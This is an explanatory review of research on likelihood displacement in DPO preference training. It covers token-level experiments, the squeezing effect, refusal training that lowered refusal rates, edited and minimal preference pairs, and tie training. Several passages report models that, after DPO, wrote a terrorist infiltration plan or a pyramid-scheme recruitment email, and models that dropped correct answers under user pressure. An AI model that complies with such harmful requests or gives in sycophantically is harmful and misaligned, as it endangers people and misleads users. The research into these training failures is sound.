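Real token vectors have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled coordinates, but Razin and colleagues checked one part of the explanation in real models. They split each difference vector into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for every model and pair they tested, so much of each update was not along the chosen token's direction.

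### The "No" over "Never" experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on single prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a particular statement about whether the end justifies the means. They first fine-tuned three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They did ten of these DPO runs for each pair of answers, with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

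| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
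| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the gains went to other forms of the chosen word, such as a lower-case version or one with a space in front, which count as separate tokens. When the answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained. The size of a fall doesn't reliably indicate the damage, since the largest, in Llama-3-8B's preference for "Yes" over "No", was harmless.

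The models ended training in a better state than these falls suggest. Each fall is the largest drop between any two steps, and the chosen token had often risen first. In Gemma-2B, "No" finished 0.84 above its starting probability despite the drop. OLMo-1B had a more serious but brief reversal. After five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight valid runs. By step 25, "Yes" had left the top three in every run, and a form of "no" had gained 0.90.

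The early reversal could still matter in practice, because developers rarely train on one pair a hundred times. It also lasted longer under IPO, another margin-based loss. After 25 steps, the probability of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was 0.50 above its starting value. But when Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, answers with the opposite meaning rose notably only in Gemma-2B. The experiment shows that training on two similar answers can promote their opposite, but not that it usually does or that the effect lasts.

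### From single tokens to whole answers

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding at each position as directly trainable. Under this simplification, how fast a third response gains probability still depends on how well its first token aligns with the difference between the pair's first tokens. It also depends on how similar its hidden embeddings are to those of the two completions, as measured by inner products. Ideally, similarity to the chosen completion would speed the gain and similarity to the rejected one would slow it, but each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that can reverse its effect.

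The coefficients depend on the model's next-token probabilities. In the formula for the chosen completion's probability, more than 69 per cent of them were positive on average, and the CHES score relies on this pattern. Razin and colleagues could not establish whether the coefficients for third responses are usually positive or negative, so their theory is better at explaining why a long chosen completion loses probability than at predicting which responses gain that probability.

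If the two completions share an opening, the first tokens that differ play the role that the opening tokens would otherwise play. In the paracetamol pair these are "Do" and "You", which carry little of the safety difference by themselves. A third response that continues with "You can" shares more text with the rejected completion, and the theory implies that this will usually push its probability down. Careless advice that continues with "It is fine to" is not pushed down for this reason. Training against one unsafe sentence may therefore allow differently worded versions of it to gain probability, although no experiment has checked this on minimal pairs.

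Which responses gain probability also depends on the other prompts in the dataset. For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues proved that training on one prompt shifts probability on another towards the first prompt's chosen token if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product. All the prompts in their experiment met that condition in all three models. By extension, a dataset full of refusals could make refusals more likely on harmless prompts, and one full of helpful answers could increase compliance on harmful prompts.

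The same analysis confirms that conflicts between pairs can lower a chosen token's probability, which is one possible reason for the losses in the GPT-2 sentiment experiment. But Yuan and colleagues' single-token format had the same conflicts, and the chosen answer still gained probability. Conflicts alone therefore can't explain the losses in their longer formats.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland focus on the half of the DPO step that pushes the rejected completion down. At a single position with fixed hidden embeddings, a downward push of one unit lowers the rejected output's logit by one minus its probability and raises every other logit by that output's own probability. Among the other outputs, the logits of those that were already likely therefore rise the most.

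| Output | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C (rejected) | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.02 |

Each value in the last column is the starting probability times *e* raised to the change in its logit, divided by the sum of these products, 1.69. B loses probability even though the step didn't target it and its logit went up, because A's logit went up more. Of the 0.13 that A gains, about 0.08 comes from C and 0.06 from B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

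For small steps, their equations imply that any output other than the rejected one gains probability if its current probability is above a threshold and loses if it is below. The threshold is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities minus the probability of the rejected output. In the example, it is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, so A gains and B loses. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more uneven or the rejected output is less likely.

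This is why other completions lose the most probability when training pushes down one that is already unlikely. Suppose B had started at 0.29 and C at only 0.01. The same step would raise A by 0.083, with only 0.008 coming from C and 0.075 from B. If training pushes down the most likely output, the threshold is zero or below, and every other output gains. Pushing down A in the original example lowers A to 0.59 and raises B to 0.28 and C to 0.13.

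On-policy data helps for the same reason. A model tends to sample completions that it gives fairly high probability, so rejecting one of them frees probability that can spread across many other responses. Text from people or other models is more likely to contain tokens that the model would rarely produce. A minimal pair can combine the two, as when a developer inserts careless advice into the model's own answer. Most of the rejected completion is then on-policy, but the inserted sentence may be very unlikely.

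Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words, and report that none of these rose during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the chosen text. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data.

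The rise shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. It is weaker evidence that the tokens that were most likely before training gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland identified the most likely token again at each measurement. They also measured this token's probability along the chosen text, not along answers the model wrote. They suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

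Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected completions before DPO, so the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the model's predictions became less concentrated. After four passes of DPO, its answers beat the ordinary version's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. In safety training, however, this remedy would first teach the model to produce the unsafe completions.

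### When the upward and downward pushes cancel

The squeezing example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen completion. Suppose B is the chosen output and training applies both pushes. B's logit rises by one, C's falls by one, and A's stays the same because the two pushes on it cancel. The probabilities become 0.55 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.03 for C. B's probability more than doubles, whereas the downward push alone would have reduced it.

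Razin and colleagues proved that, more generally, the chosen token never loses probability when answers are a single token and hidden embeddings are fixed. They conclude that the squeezing effect cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland agree that the pushes cancel when the text before the two tokens is identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. In a minimal pair, the text is identical up to the first differing word, so squeezing should begin only after that word. Even there the contexts are similar, so much of the effect may cancel. Squeezing may therefore affect minimal pairs less than pairs of unrelated answers, but nobody has tested this inference directly.

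The assumption of frozen hidden embeddings also explains why the "No" over "Never" experiment does not contradict a theorem of Yuan and colleagues. They proved that in a single-token pair, the chosen token gains probability and the rejected one loses it, provided that the hidden embeddings are frozen and the model starts out evenly divided among a set of tokens. Razin and colleagues proved that with frozen embeddings the chosen token does not lose probability even without the even start, so the frozen embeddings are the assumption that matters. In the invented two-coordinate example, the movement of the hidden embedding lowers "No" by 0.15. The update to the token vectors raises it by 0.2 times the squared length of the hidden embedding, so "No" falls only if that squared length is below 0.75.

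The chosen word became more likely in Yuan and colleagues' single-token GPT-2 test, but this doesn't contradict the falls in the other three models either. Yuan and colleagues trained on many prompts and plotted an overall trend. Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time and recorded the largest drop in each run, which would include temporary falls that an average may not show.

### Models that mostly refuse and models that mostly comply

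The two accounts lead to different expectations for harmful prompts, depending on the model's habits and the contents of the pair.

| Model and training pair | Embedding geometry | Squeezing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuses, two refusals | Compliance may gain | Other refusals gain |
| Mostly refuses, refusal over compliance | Other refusals gain | Other refusals gain |
| Mostly complies, two refusals | Compliance may gain | Compliance gains |
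| Mostly complies, refusal over compliance | Refusals gain | Depends on how likely the rejected answer was |

The embedding-geometry and squeezing explanations disagree most clearly about a model that mostly refuses and is trained on pairs of refusals. If embedding geometry is right, subtracting one refusal from the other may remove much of what makes them refusals, just as subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of the negative meaning. Squeezing would instead make the model's usual refusal more likely, which would be harmless. The evidence favours embedding geometry, because Razin and colleagues later found that training two models that mostly refused made them comply more often.

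When a model mostly complies, squeezing makes the gains depend on which harmful answer the developer rejects. Rejecting the model's most likely harmful answer can raise the probability of every other response, including refusals, whereas rejecting an unusual one may instead raise the probability of the most common harmful answer. Embedding geometry favours refusals in both cases, but they start from a low probability, so the model may still comply most of the time.

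Squeezing reinforces a model's existing habits, so its effect on harmless prompts depends on those habits. A model that usually gives the paracetamol warning would become more likely to give it, and one that usually refuses medical questions would refuse them more often. These predictions are only rough for whole answers, because squeezing acts on one token at a time. Both "I can't help with that" and "I can explain that" begin with "I", so extra probability on "I" doesn't determine which answer follows.

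### A 2026 test of the squeezing effect

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether sharpness-aware minimization, which should limit squeezing, also protects the chosen completion. The method moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. According to their analysis, which also assumes fixed hidden embeddings, squeezing grows fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and the method slows this growth.

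The first experiment reproduced squeezing in a small three-class classifier. After the classifier was trained to favour class 0, pushing down class 1 also lowered the probability of the untouched class 2. The second experiment trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B on ordinary preference data. With sharpness-aware minimization, chosen completions gained probability, rejected ones lost it more slowly, and the probability of the model's most confident response stopped rising.

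The squeezing account predicts this combination, which also fits the run by Mouiche and Bahi in which the most likely output gained probability while both completions lost it. But the method alters the update from the whole loss, so it could also help the chosen completion in other ways. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the gains followed the difference between token vectors, so their results don't rule out embedding geometry as an explanation.

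They also trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe prompts, using a less computationally intensive version of the method that perturbs only the output layer. On the training prompts, plain DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent, while DPO with this method raised it to 81.4 per cent. On the test prompts, the rate was 72.3 per cent before training, 70.8 per cent after plain DPO and 75.4 per cent after DPO with the method. With only about 65 test prompts, that is one fewer refusal than before training under plain DPO and two more with the method. Squeezing alone does not easily explain the drop under plain DPO, since the model already refused most of these prompts, but the drop is too small to decide between the two accounts.

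## An experiment in which refusal training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, and both refused less often afterward. This is the most direct evidence that displacement can make a model less safe. Google's small Gemma-2B-IT model refused 80.5 per cent of the training prompts before DPO and 54.8 per cent after it. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusals of test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to teach refusal and included no helpfulness data, so the drop was not a trade-off for a more helpful model.

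### Sampling and ranking the responses

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts and dropped 15 that lacked the human-labelled responses needed for a later comparison. They used 85 per cent of the rest (about 370 prompts) for training and the remainder (about 65) for testing.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model developed for the benchmark labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals ranked above non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, chose the preferred one. Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs for a single pass in batches of 32, which took about a dozen updates.

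Most pairs were ties, because both models already refused most of the prompts. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both completions were refusals. The contents of the other pairs can be roughly estimated from each model's refusal rate, which equals the share of prompts with two refusals plus half the share with exactly one. Llama's refusal rate was 74.4 per cent. If pairs with two refusals account for more than 70 points of that, fewer than 9 per cent of its pairs can have contained exactly one refusal, and at least 21 per cent must have contained none. For Gemma, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 21 per cent for pairs with exactly one refusal. These estimates are rough because the models sampled the training responses at a slightly higher temperature, a setting for randomness, than the responses used to calculate the refusal rates.

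So perhaps 30 of Llama's 370 pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The others ranked one refusal above another, or one harmful answer above another. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of DPO on pairs in which both responses are of the same kind.

### What the models lost

Llama's 41-point drop means it refused about 150 fewer training prompts, and Gemma refused about 95 fewer. The average log-probability of the chosen completions fell by 59.2 for Gemma and by 48.1 for Llama, though Llama's figure varied widely across three runs (standard deviation 22.1). These averages combine short refusals with harmful answers of up to 512 tokens, so they can't be used to work out how much the log-probability of the refusals alone fell. With IPO instead of DPO, the log-probability of the chosen completions fell more, by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, and refusal rates also fell.

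A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean more harmful answers. Zbib and colleagues, for example, found confused replies among their non-refusals. But Razin and colleagues print examples of real compliance. Before DPO, Gemma twice declined to outline how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but afterward it produced a plan with headings for recruitment, training and logistics. The examples do not show how many of the lost refusals became usable harmful answers.

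Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the pairs of two refusals, and separately on only the pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases the chosen completions became less likely and refusal rates fell, as with the full dataset. The result for two refusals matches the "No" over "Never" experiment, in which training on two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

The drop in refusals after training on pairs of two non-refusals is harder to explain in the same way. If training a model to prefer one refusal over another weakens refusal, training it to prefer one harmful answer over another should weaken compliance. A model that has just given two harmful answers to a prompt already rarely refuses that prompt, so most of the drop must have occurred on prompts outside the training subset. Either the harmful completions made compliance more likely on other prompts, or the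 training disrupted the models' tendency to refuse more generally.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues compared plain DPO with three alternatives. The first added a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards raising the probability of the chosen completion. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench that a range of models had written and people had labelled. Each gold pair ranked a randomly selected refusal above a randomly selected non-refusal. The third kept only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which were normalized for length so that the filter would not simply favour certain lengths.

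| Training | Pairs | Learning rate | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | About 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | About 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | About 370 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | About 18 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

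The last row shows that chosen completions can lose probability without making the model less safe. After filtering, Gemma's chosen completions still lost about three quarters as much log-probability as under plain DPO, but the model refused more often than before training. Pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, and for such pairs the probability can move from the chosen refusal to other refusals. A developer who tracked only the chosen completions would have seen both runs as similar failures and missed that the model became more dangerous under plain DPO but safer after filtering.

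Razin and colleagues gave the supervised term an advantage in the comparison by trying three strengths and keeping the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. It still raised refusals less than filtering did. One likely reason is that the term trains the model to give whichever answer PairRM preferred, even when both answers are harmful, as they were in about a fifth or more of Llama's pairs.

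The success of the gold pairs is hard to attribute to a single cause. Razin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each dataset, and the rate for the gold pairs was a fifth of the rate in the other runs. All the gold pairs also ranked a refusal above a compliant response, whereas few of the original pairs did. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that on-policy data is safer, because training on the models' own responses reduced refusals here and training on other models' responses did not. Whether a pair contrasted refusal with compliance probably mattered more than which model wrote the responses.

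Filtering also shortened training. One pass over 18 pairs in batches of 32 is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs, or about two updates, gave results like those for 5 per cent, but refusals fell when the filter kept more than 15 per cent. Shorter training might therefore account for part of the protection. It would not explain the rise in refusals, which suggests that the models learned something useful from the low-scoring pairs. A run on a random 5 per cent would help separate the effect of shorter training from that of selecting low-scoring pairs, but none of the four runs used a random subset.

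None of the four simply discarded the ties, either. The judge had already labelled every response, so a developer could keep only the mixed pairs without computing a CHES score, and the results don't show how much the score adds to those labels. The experiment also measured refusals only on unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the remedies made the model refuse more safe prompts, as has happened in other DPO runs.

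### Preferences decided at random

According to a footnote, Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using PairRM. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on gradient entanglement, which requires the rejected completion to have the larger gradient. If a tie between two refusals is broken at random, the rejected one will have the larger gradient only half the time.

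The formulas for a single training step then predict a gain on average. In the earlier example with squared norms of 4 and 9, the chosen completion changes by −*C* under one labeling and by +4*C* under the other, an average gain of 1.5*C*. For any pair of gradients *a* and *b*, the average is

$$\frac{C}{2}\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

which is never negative. Other tied pairs do not remove the difficulty, because swapping the labels of a pair reverses the update it produces at the start of training. Their effects on any particular refusal should roughly cancel out over many random labelings. And since the models saw each pair only once, earlier updates on a pair could not have made its rejected completion's gradient larger.

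So something the first-order formulas omit probably contributed to the drop. Large steps are a plausible candidate, since the formulas hold only for small ones. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the largest one that reduced the loss over training. For plain DPO, that rate was fifty times the one they used in their single-token and UltraFeedback experiments. They do not report refusal rates at the lower learning rates, which would show whether smaller steps avoid the drop.

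Part of the fall in log-probability may also be a side effect of training on a model's own samples. On average, text sampled from a model has a higher log-probability under that model than under any other (Gibbs' inequality). Any substantial change to the model therefore tends to make its earlier responses less likely, unless training specifically promotes them, as the supervised term did. This could help explain why the chosen completions lost probability even in the filtered run but gained it in the run on gold responses, which came from other models.

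These points weaken the claim that displacement by itself caused the loss of refusals. Earlier studies that Razin and colleagues cite found that supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can also make a model less safe, so many kinds of large update may easily disrupt refusal. The best evidence for the claim is the run with the supervised term. It used the same pairs and learning rate as plain DPO, and when the chosen completions stopped losing probability, refusals stopped falling. But the term also trained the models directly to refuse, which could have preserved refusals by itself.

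### From two refusals to one changed sentence

The completions in this experiment were alike because the same model wrote both and usually responded the same way both times, not because anyone edited one to create the other. Some pairs were still nearly minimal. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused twice in slightly different words and ended both refusals with an identical offer of other help. After DPO, it wrote a recruitment email.

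The words that differ in that pair have no bearing on safety, whereas those in the paracetamol pair determine whether the completion is safe. The experiment therefore applies most directly to pairs that correct the tone or wording of a refusal, for example by ranking a polite refusal above a curt one. A developer might think such pairs are harmless because both completions are safe.

When two completions differ only in one sentence, which is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the pair resembles the mixed pairs because only one completion is acceptable, but it also resembles the double refusals because the completions have so much in common. None of the runs separated these two properties. Changing one sentence would probably leave most of the model's internal representation of the answer nearly the same, so a CHES filter might well discard the paracetamol pair along with the double refusals,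 even though that pair contains exactly the distinction the developer wants to teach.

Double refusals become more common as models get safer. If a model refuses unsafe prompts 99 per cent of the time and the two responses in each pair are independent, about 98 per cent of pairs will contain two refusals. A procedure that always marks one response as preferred will then produce training data in which almost every pair is a tie between two refusals. Razin and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when developers repeat preference training in rounds, because each round starts with a model that is already partly aligned.

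### Later runs and newer models

Later experiments on comparable models also reduced refusals, but by much less. Gemma-2B-IT started from the same refusal rate in Luo and colleagues' refusal training, but plain DPO lowered it by only about a seventh as much. If the prompts and preference pairs were as similar as the matching starting rates suggest, the size of the drop must depend heavily on training settings. Zbib and colleagues also found a small drop in Qwen2.5-7B, though their training data included benign prompts as well.

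All of these models date from 2024, and the two in the original experiment have 2 and 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues do not claim that preference training always has this effect, and note that developers have used it successfully to align other models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* includes tests of its method on the newer Qwen3 and Gemma-3, both released in 2025. It reports higher win rates than with existing methods, and changes in likelihood that are consistent with less displacement. Win rates measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers, so they cannot establish whether refusal training still reduces refusals on these models.

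The same paper objects that CHES filtering discards pairs that may still contain useful information. Its alternative, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's parameters, checks whether each one makes the chosen completion more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that makes both completions less likely counts as a failure, although the DPO loss might reward it. The objection is reasonable for pairs in which a small difference matters, as in the paracetamol example. It is weaker for the double refusals in this experiment, where random labels worked no worse than PairRM's, so the rankings seem to have contained little useful information.

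## Evidence in favour of closely matched pairs

Filtering out similar pairs leaves a developer with dissimilar ones. When two completions differ in many ways, the preference label doesn't indicate which difference the preference is based on, and the model can lower the DPO loss by learning any of them. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a safe answer that is strict and brief paired with an unsafe one that is detailed. A model could widen the margin on such a pair by learning to write less, without learning anything about danger. It might then leave out useful help when someone asks a harmless medical question. The completions in a minimal pair have almost no incidental differences of this kind for the model to learn.

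### Learning the wrong difference

Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not solve this problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. Some features determine how good a response is, while others, which they call spurious, merely accompany quality in the training data. They prove that DPO generally gives spurious features some weight. If chosen completions have more of a spurious feature on average, DPO rewards it from the first training step. If the feature tends to rise and fall with quality from pair to pair, DPO gives it some of the weight that quality deserves, even when chosen and rejected completions have the same amount of it on average. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize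 better*, stress that this happens even with correct labels and unlimited data.

The model that wrote an answer can be such a feature. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. In 125,000 of its preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. OLMo abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user in 12 per cent of test conversations before DPO and 32 per cent after it, although the data contained no examples of this behaviour. The larger Qwen model abandons correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO transferred this difference to OLMo through answers on other subjects. Training on these pairs alone brought the rate to 35 per cent, and swapping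 the chosen and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6 per cent.

Six other contrastive losses raised the rate of sycophancy at least as much as DPO, and filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs did not lower it. Blank and colleagues suggest taking both answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy. Editing one answer to make the other should match the two more closely, because most of the text then comes from a single author. However, Blank and colleagues did not test edited pairs, and the editor's habits could still show in the edited answer.

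### Revised answers in the CLAIR study

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested edited pairs, which they made with a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revised the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen completion and the original the rejected one. In one pair, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three.

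They built three other datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the on-policy dataset, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama. The off-policy dataset reused UltraFeedback's judged answers by other models. The last, Stronger Preferred, paired Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, and always marked GPT-4-turbo's as chosen. It differs from CLAIR mainly in that GPT-4-turbo did not revise Llama's answer.

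Llama was trained on each dataset for 18 epochs, or full passes through the data, and tested after each epoch on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the best gain among the 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on two versions of the benchmark with different questions. APO-zero is an anchored loss, which specifies the direction each completion's probability should move. It raises the chosen completion's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

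| Dataset | Token overlap | Edit distance (characters) | DPO, June 2024 | APO-zero, June | DPO, August 2024 | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| On-policy | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Off-policy | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

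On the June questions, the revised pairs produced the largest gain in the study with APO-zero and almost none with DPO, so whether the same data helps can depend on the loss. The size of this effect is less certain, because the gap between the two losses shrinks from 7.1 points in June to 0.9 in August. These scores also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, so they may partly reflect luck. Averaged over all 18, APO-zero was still ahead, by 4.6 points in June and 1.6 in August.

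The comparison with Stronger Preferred is the best evidence for close pairs. CLAIR scored 5.5 to 11 points higher under both losses and on both sets of questions. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's new answers alone raised the best June score by 2.45 points, so the answers were useful training data, but they did harm when DPO contrasted them with Llama's own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that contrastive losses exploit any difference between the two completions, and that many of the differences in Stronger Preferred had nothing to do with quality. Log-probabilities moved in much the same way on both datasets, so likelihood displacement does not explain why one helped and the other hurt.

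CLAIR has a much smaller advantage over the on-policy pairs. It led by 3.0 points in June and 0.6 in August with APO-zero, but with DPO it trailed by 3.45 points in June and was about level in August. These figures give a developer who plans to use plain DPO little reason to revise answers instead of sampling two and judging them.

### How minimal the revisions were

The overlap figures make the result harder to apply to one-sentence edits. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The CLAIR pairs had an average overlap of 43 per cent and an average edit distance of 1,108 characters, whereas the paracetamol pair would have an overlap above 90 per cent and an edit distance of at most 14 characters. Two separate answers by Llama to the same prompt overlapped by 39 per cent, so GPT-4-turbo's "minimal" revisions were only slightly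 closer to the original than a second attempt by Llama would have been.

The revisions did not remove the length cue either. After DPO on the CLAIR pairs, Llama's answers to another set of test prompts grew by 966 characters on average, compared with 597 after DPO on Stronger Preferred.

The direction of the edit may also have helped. In a CLAIR pair, the rejected completion is the model's own text and so fairly probable, while the chosen one contains another model's changes. The chosen completion should therefore tend to have the larger gradient and gain probability. On held-out pairs, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero, which kept both completions' probabilities highest, then drifted towards the behaviour of a second anchored loss that lowers both. However, DPO did this on all four datasets, so the pattern only weakly supports the explanation. A developer who inserts careless advice into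 the model's own sound answer does the opposite, making the rejected completion the improbable one. CLAIR's results may not carry over to such pairs, and they provide no evidence about safety because MixEval-Hard measures capability.

### Rejected answers with one small error

A later dataset for models that answer questions about images comes much closer to true minimal pairs. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) took correct answers from an existing training set and had GPT-4o insert an error while keeping the style and length. For a picture of aircraft, the chosen completion is "There are four planes visible in the image", and the rejected one has "six" instead of "four". The average edit distance between the two answers was 6 words across 30,000 pairs, against 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets. People checked 500 of the pairs and found that 97 per cent met the criteria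 for a plausible but wrong answer.

Using plain DPO, Wadhawan and colleagues raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 6.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 1.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. The models also became less inclined to answer "Yes" regardless of the question. Models trained on the earlier datasets soon learned to tell chosen from rejected answers and then stopped improving at it. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had found a shortcut in style or length. Some of the advantage over the earlier datasets may come from other differences, because the comparison used models that other teams had trained and released.

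This is the best evidence that DPO can learn from completions that differ in one word. The edit also goes in the direction a safety developer would often choose, from a sound answer to a faulty one. But better benchmark scores don't show that the chosen completions kept their probability. If "There are four planes visible in the image" had lost probability to "Four planes are visible", the scores would not have dropped. In the paracetamol pair, the probability might go to reworded careless advice, so these results don't show that such a pair is safe to train on.

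### Pairs with a small difference in quality

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define closeness differently in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, where a pair is difficult if a language model gave its two answers nearly equal ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, and the model's win rates were lower when the ratings were closer. Their remedy, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387. It outperformed DPO on three benchmarks judged by a language model.

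The MixDPO paper suggests that difficult pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, because slight differences between nearly identical responses give unstable gradients. But responses with equal ratings can have very different text, as when two essays both deserve seven out of ten and share hardly a sentence. The paracetamol answers share most of their sentences but deserve very different ratings. Because of that difference in ratings, MixDPO would train on the pair with DPO, so its success is no evidence about what happens to such pairs.

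On refusal data, MixDPO would have the same weakness as the supervised term in Razin and colleagues' experiment, because it can also train the model on the preferred answer when both answers are harmful. A developer would need to check that the preferred answer is acceptable in itself before using the pair for supervised training.

### Ties with balanced labels

A minimal pair holds everything constant except the difference that matters. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose in their work on spurious features, does the reverse. It adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, style or other irrelevant features, and randomly labels one response in each pair as chosen. Since neither kind of response is chosen more often, the model can't lower its loss on these pairs by favouring long or short answers. The method doesn't change the DPO loss function, and the responses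 need only be roughly equal in value.

In the main test, a language model chose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, while irrelevant facts such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model was right 92 per cent of the time on similar data, but only 74 per cent when the irrelevant facts were uncorrelated with quality and 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed. With ties added, accuracy was still 92 per cent on similar data and rose to 83 and 87 per cent on the other two tests. The hotels are synthetic, and the ties were designed to vary the irrelevant facts, so the result shows how well the method works when the developer knows which features to vary.

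Can tied pairs cause displacement? Earlier evidence gives reason to worry, because Razin and colleagues' refusal training consisted largely of ties. Neither tie-training study reports the probabilities of the two completions, so the answer that follows is an inference. It starts from a formula in Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, for the gradient of a tie averaged over both labels. Carried over to a neural network, with *g_A* and *g_B* for the gradients of the two responses, the average step is

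$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)(g_A - g_B)$$

where *m* is β times the amount by which the margin of *A* over *B* has grown since training began. At the start *m* is zero, so the average step is zero and neither response loses probability. If training on other pairs later favours *A*, the tie pushes back as though *B* were the chosen completion. Gradient entanglement can then lower both responses, but the push is weak. At *m* = 0.2 it is about a ninth as strong as the push from an ordinary preference pair with the same margin.

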